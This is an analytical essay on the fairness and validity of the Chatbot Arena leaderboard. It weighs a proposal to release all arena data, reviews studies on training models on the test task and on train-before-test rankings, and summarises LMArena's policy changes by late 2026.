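Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, argues in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025) that limits on data collection would not put providers on equal terms. He points out that providers would keep the data they already have, and that those with more models would continue to collect more. Rich laboratories can also buy human preference data elsewhere. He proposes that LMArena release all its data, so that everyone developing a future model has the same arena data.

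He expects any extra data a rich laboratory buys to be worth little once everyone has such a large collection. Cohere's training experiment gives this some support, since about three quarters of the gain in Arena points came from the first 50,000 examples. But the experiment used one small model with little tuning, and a leading laboratory might have more use for examples in rare languages or on specialist questions.

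Releasing all the data would leave some inequalities in place. Providers that host their own models would still see prompts first unless the Arena released them immediately. Large companies also have stronger models for writing training answers and more computing power for training. The release would also have to include battles with unreleased models and conversations in which visitors chose the model themselves, or the largest collections would remain partly private.

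LMArena disputes that the existing arrangement is unfair. In its response to the study, it wrote that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more. It also argued that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and that any non-trivial rise in score requires a substantially better model.

Users do benefit if developers learn to produce answers that people prefer. But this is a better argument for sharing the data widely than for the current distribution, because if arena data helps Google build a more useful model, it could help a university group do the same.

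### Fair preparation and general capability

The contest is fair if every provider can prepare for it equally. Its ranking is valid for another purpose, such as legal work, if models that rank higher also do better at that work. Full release of the data would make the contest fairer, but its effect on validity is uncertain.

Suppose that on general capability alone, one model would score 1,450 and another 1,460. Only the weaker model's provider has arena data, and it gains 40 points from it, so the weaker model leads by 1,490 to 1,460. If the Arena releases the data and the stronger model also gains 40 points, the stronger model leads by 1,500 to 1,490, and the ranking matches general capability. But if the stronger model gains only ten points, because its provider cares more about coding customers, the weaker model still leads by 1,490 to 1,470. Both providers have equal access to the data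 in both cases, but only the first ranking is a good guide to other uses.

Dominguez-Olmedo calls this kind of preparation "training on the test task". It differs from cheating because the developer trains on similar tasks, not on the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured its effect on 56 base models. They fitted the formula

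$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

C is the amount of computation used in a model's original training, c<sub>e</sub> is the point where models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' lead over older models with the same training computation. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems.

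They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related examples, about 100,000 for multiple-choice questions and 600,000 for mathematics. The lead fell to half a point on both tests. As a check, they gave this training to only some copies of the older models, and those copies led the others by 9 and 22 points. When they trained both groups further on the same material, those leads almost disappeared too.

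Newer models seem to have practised the type of question more than they memorised answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no significant lead until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. A developer with Arena vote data could gain in a similar way, by learning what kind of answer wins votes without seeing next month's prompts.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether equal preparation also makes rankings agree. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared every pair of benchmarks with Kendall's τ:

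$$\tau = \frac{\text{model pairs in the same order} - \text{model pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all model pairs}}$$

The extra training raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from about 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This gives some reason to hope that equal preparation would make the Arena's rankings more valid as well as fairer. But the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests with right answers, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers also prepared the models for both benchmarks they were comparing, whereas training every model on arena data would prepare them equally for the Arena but not for a buyer's legal work.

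Another of their results points to the same difficulty. They ranked models by how well each predicted ordinary text before the extra training, and compared that ranking with the one from benchmark results afterwards. The two rankings agreed well for base models (τ = 0.78), but only moderately for models already trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51), which include chat models like those on the Arena.

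The method also ranks models by potential, meaning what they can do after further training. This ranking is useful to a company that will adapt a model to its own work. Someone who will use a chatbot as sold needs to know how it performs now, and Zhang and colleagues keep ordinary testing for that purpose.

The Arena could not easily apply the method to its top models, because all of the top ten in October 2026 were proprietary, and outsiders cannot give such models identical training unless the provider allows it. Each newly trained copy would also need its own votes. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a separate training set. It trains a model on a single example from the benchmark, then applies reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to the remaining questions. This made rankings on two mathematics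 tests agree much more closely, but it still requires changing the models.

Full release would give every provider the same data and let each decide how much to train on it, so it is a much looser remedy than identical training.

### What the reforms would cost

Visitors would get weaker answers on average if the Arena stopped favouring high-scoring models. In the example with ten models, the average score of the models visitors see falls from 1,472 under score-weighted sampling to 1,448 under uniform sampling. That is a small drop, equivalent to lowering a model's expected win rate by about three percentage points. But the proportion of battles between two of the weakest models rises from about 9% to 33%. Visitors may well notice that more, and if they leave, every provider gets less data.

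Releasing all the conversations poses a greater privacy risk. The Arena uses software to remove personal and sensitive data before it shares conversations, but no filter catches everything. By June 2026 the platform had collected 700 million conversations. If one in a hundred contained personal details and the software missed one in a hundred of those, a full release would expose personal details in 70,000 conversations. Visitors consent to publication when they accept the terms, but they may paste in details about other people who have not consented.

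Developers would also find it easier to tune models to the test. Arena has shown that this can work for images. It took FLUX.2-dev to second place and reported that training on its votes lifted Ideogram 4 above every publicly listed open-source model. Dominguez-Olmedo thinks the added pressure would be useful because it would force people to ask how much a high rank matters. That is reasonable for researchers, but buyers who treat the top rank as a sign of general quality could be misled more often.

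Full release would give away much of what the Arena sells. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, an analysis of the company, identifies the stream of prompts and votes as the Arena's main asset. The same votes support its paid evaluations and train Max, a product that chooses which model should handle a request. The Arena could probably still charge for fast, private evaluations, but competitors could train similar products on its data. A delayed release would protect some of this income but leave smaller providers with older prompts.

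### Changes by late 2026

The Arena adopted only a few of these proposals:

| Proposal | Arena's position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | No; the provider receives the results privately |
| Cap private variants | No; a provider may test several, as capacity allows |
| Remove models evenly by licence class | No |
| Sample by uncertainty alone | No; chances are "typically uniform", with adjustments |
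| List removed models | Yes |
| Publish sampling rates regularly | No such commitment in the policy |
| Release all arena data | No; it releases a fraction |

LMArena's September 2025 policy included a public list of retired models and an explicit right to test several variants. That right addresses the complaint that only some providers knew about private testing, but it also lets the heaviest testers continue. LMArena then added a tag for preliminary scores on 18 September. The tag covers more models than LMArena had promised in its response.

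Outsiders can now check more easily whether the Arena has removed a model, but its removal policy has become vaguer, which makes the decisions harder to dispute. The policy that Singh and colleagues criticised set a minimum of 3,000 votes, and one of its grounds for removal was that more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. The latest policy gives no minimum number of votes, refers only to "multiple" providers, and presents its reasons for removal as examples.

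Other changes affected the scores more than they affected the distribution of data. According to its changelog, the Arena improved the weighting that reduces the influence of frequently sampled battles on 23 July 2025. This widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In 2026 it also began requiring listed models to stay available for at least 30 days, which makes it harder to enter a model only for publicity.

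A change to the Arena's direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a chosen model, may spread data more widely. Since March 2026, the Arena has turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Both models receive the earlier conversation as context, so their providers gain access to some chats that previously went only to the provider the visitor had chosen. The Arena began counting votes from these battles in May. Voters favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers, so the Arena added a correction to the Bradley–Terry formula.
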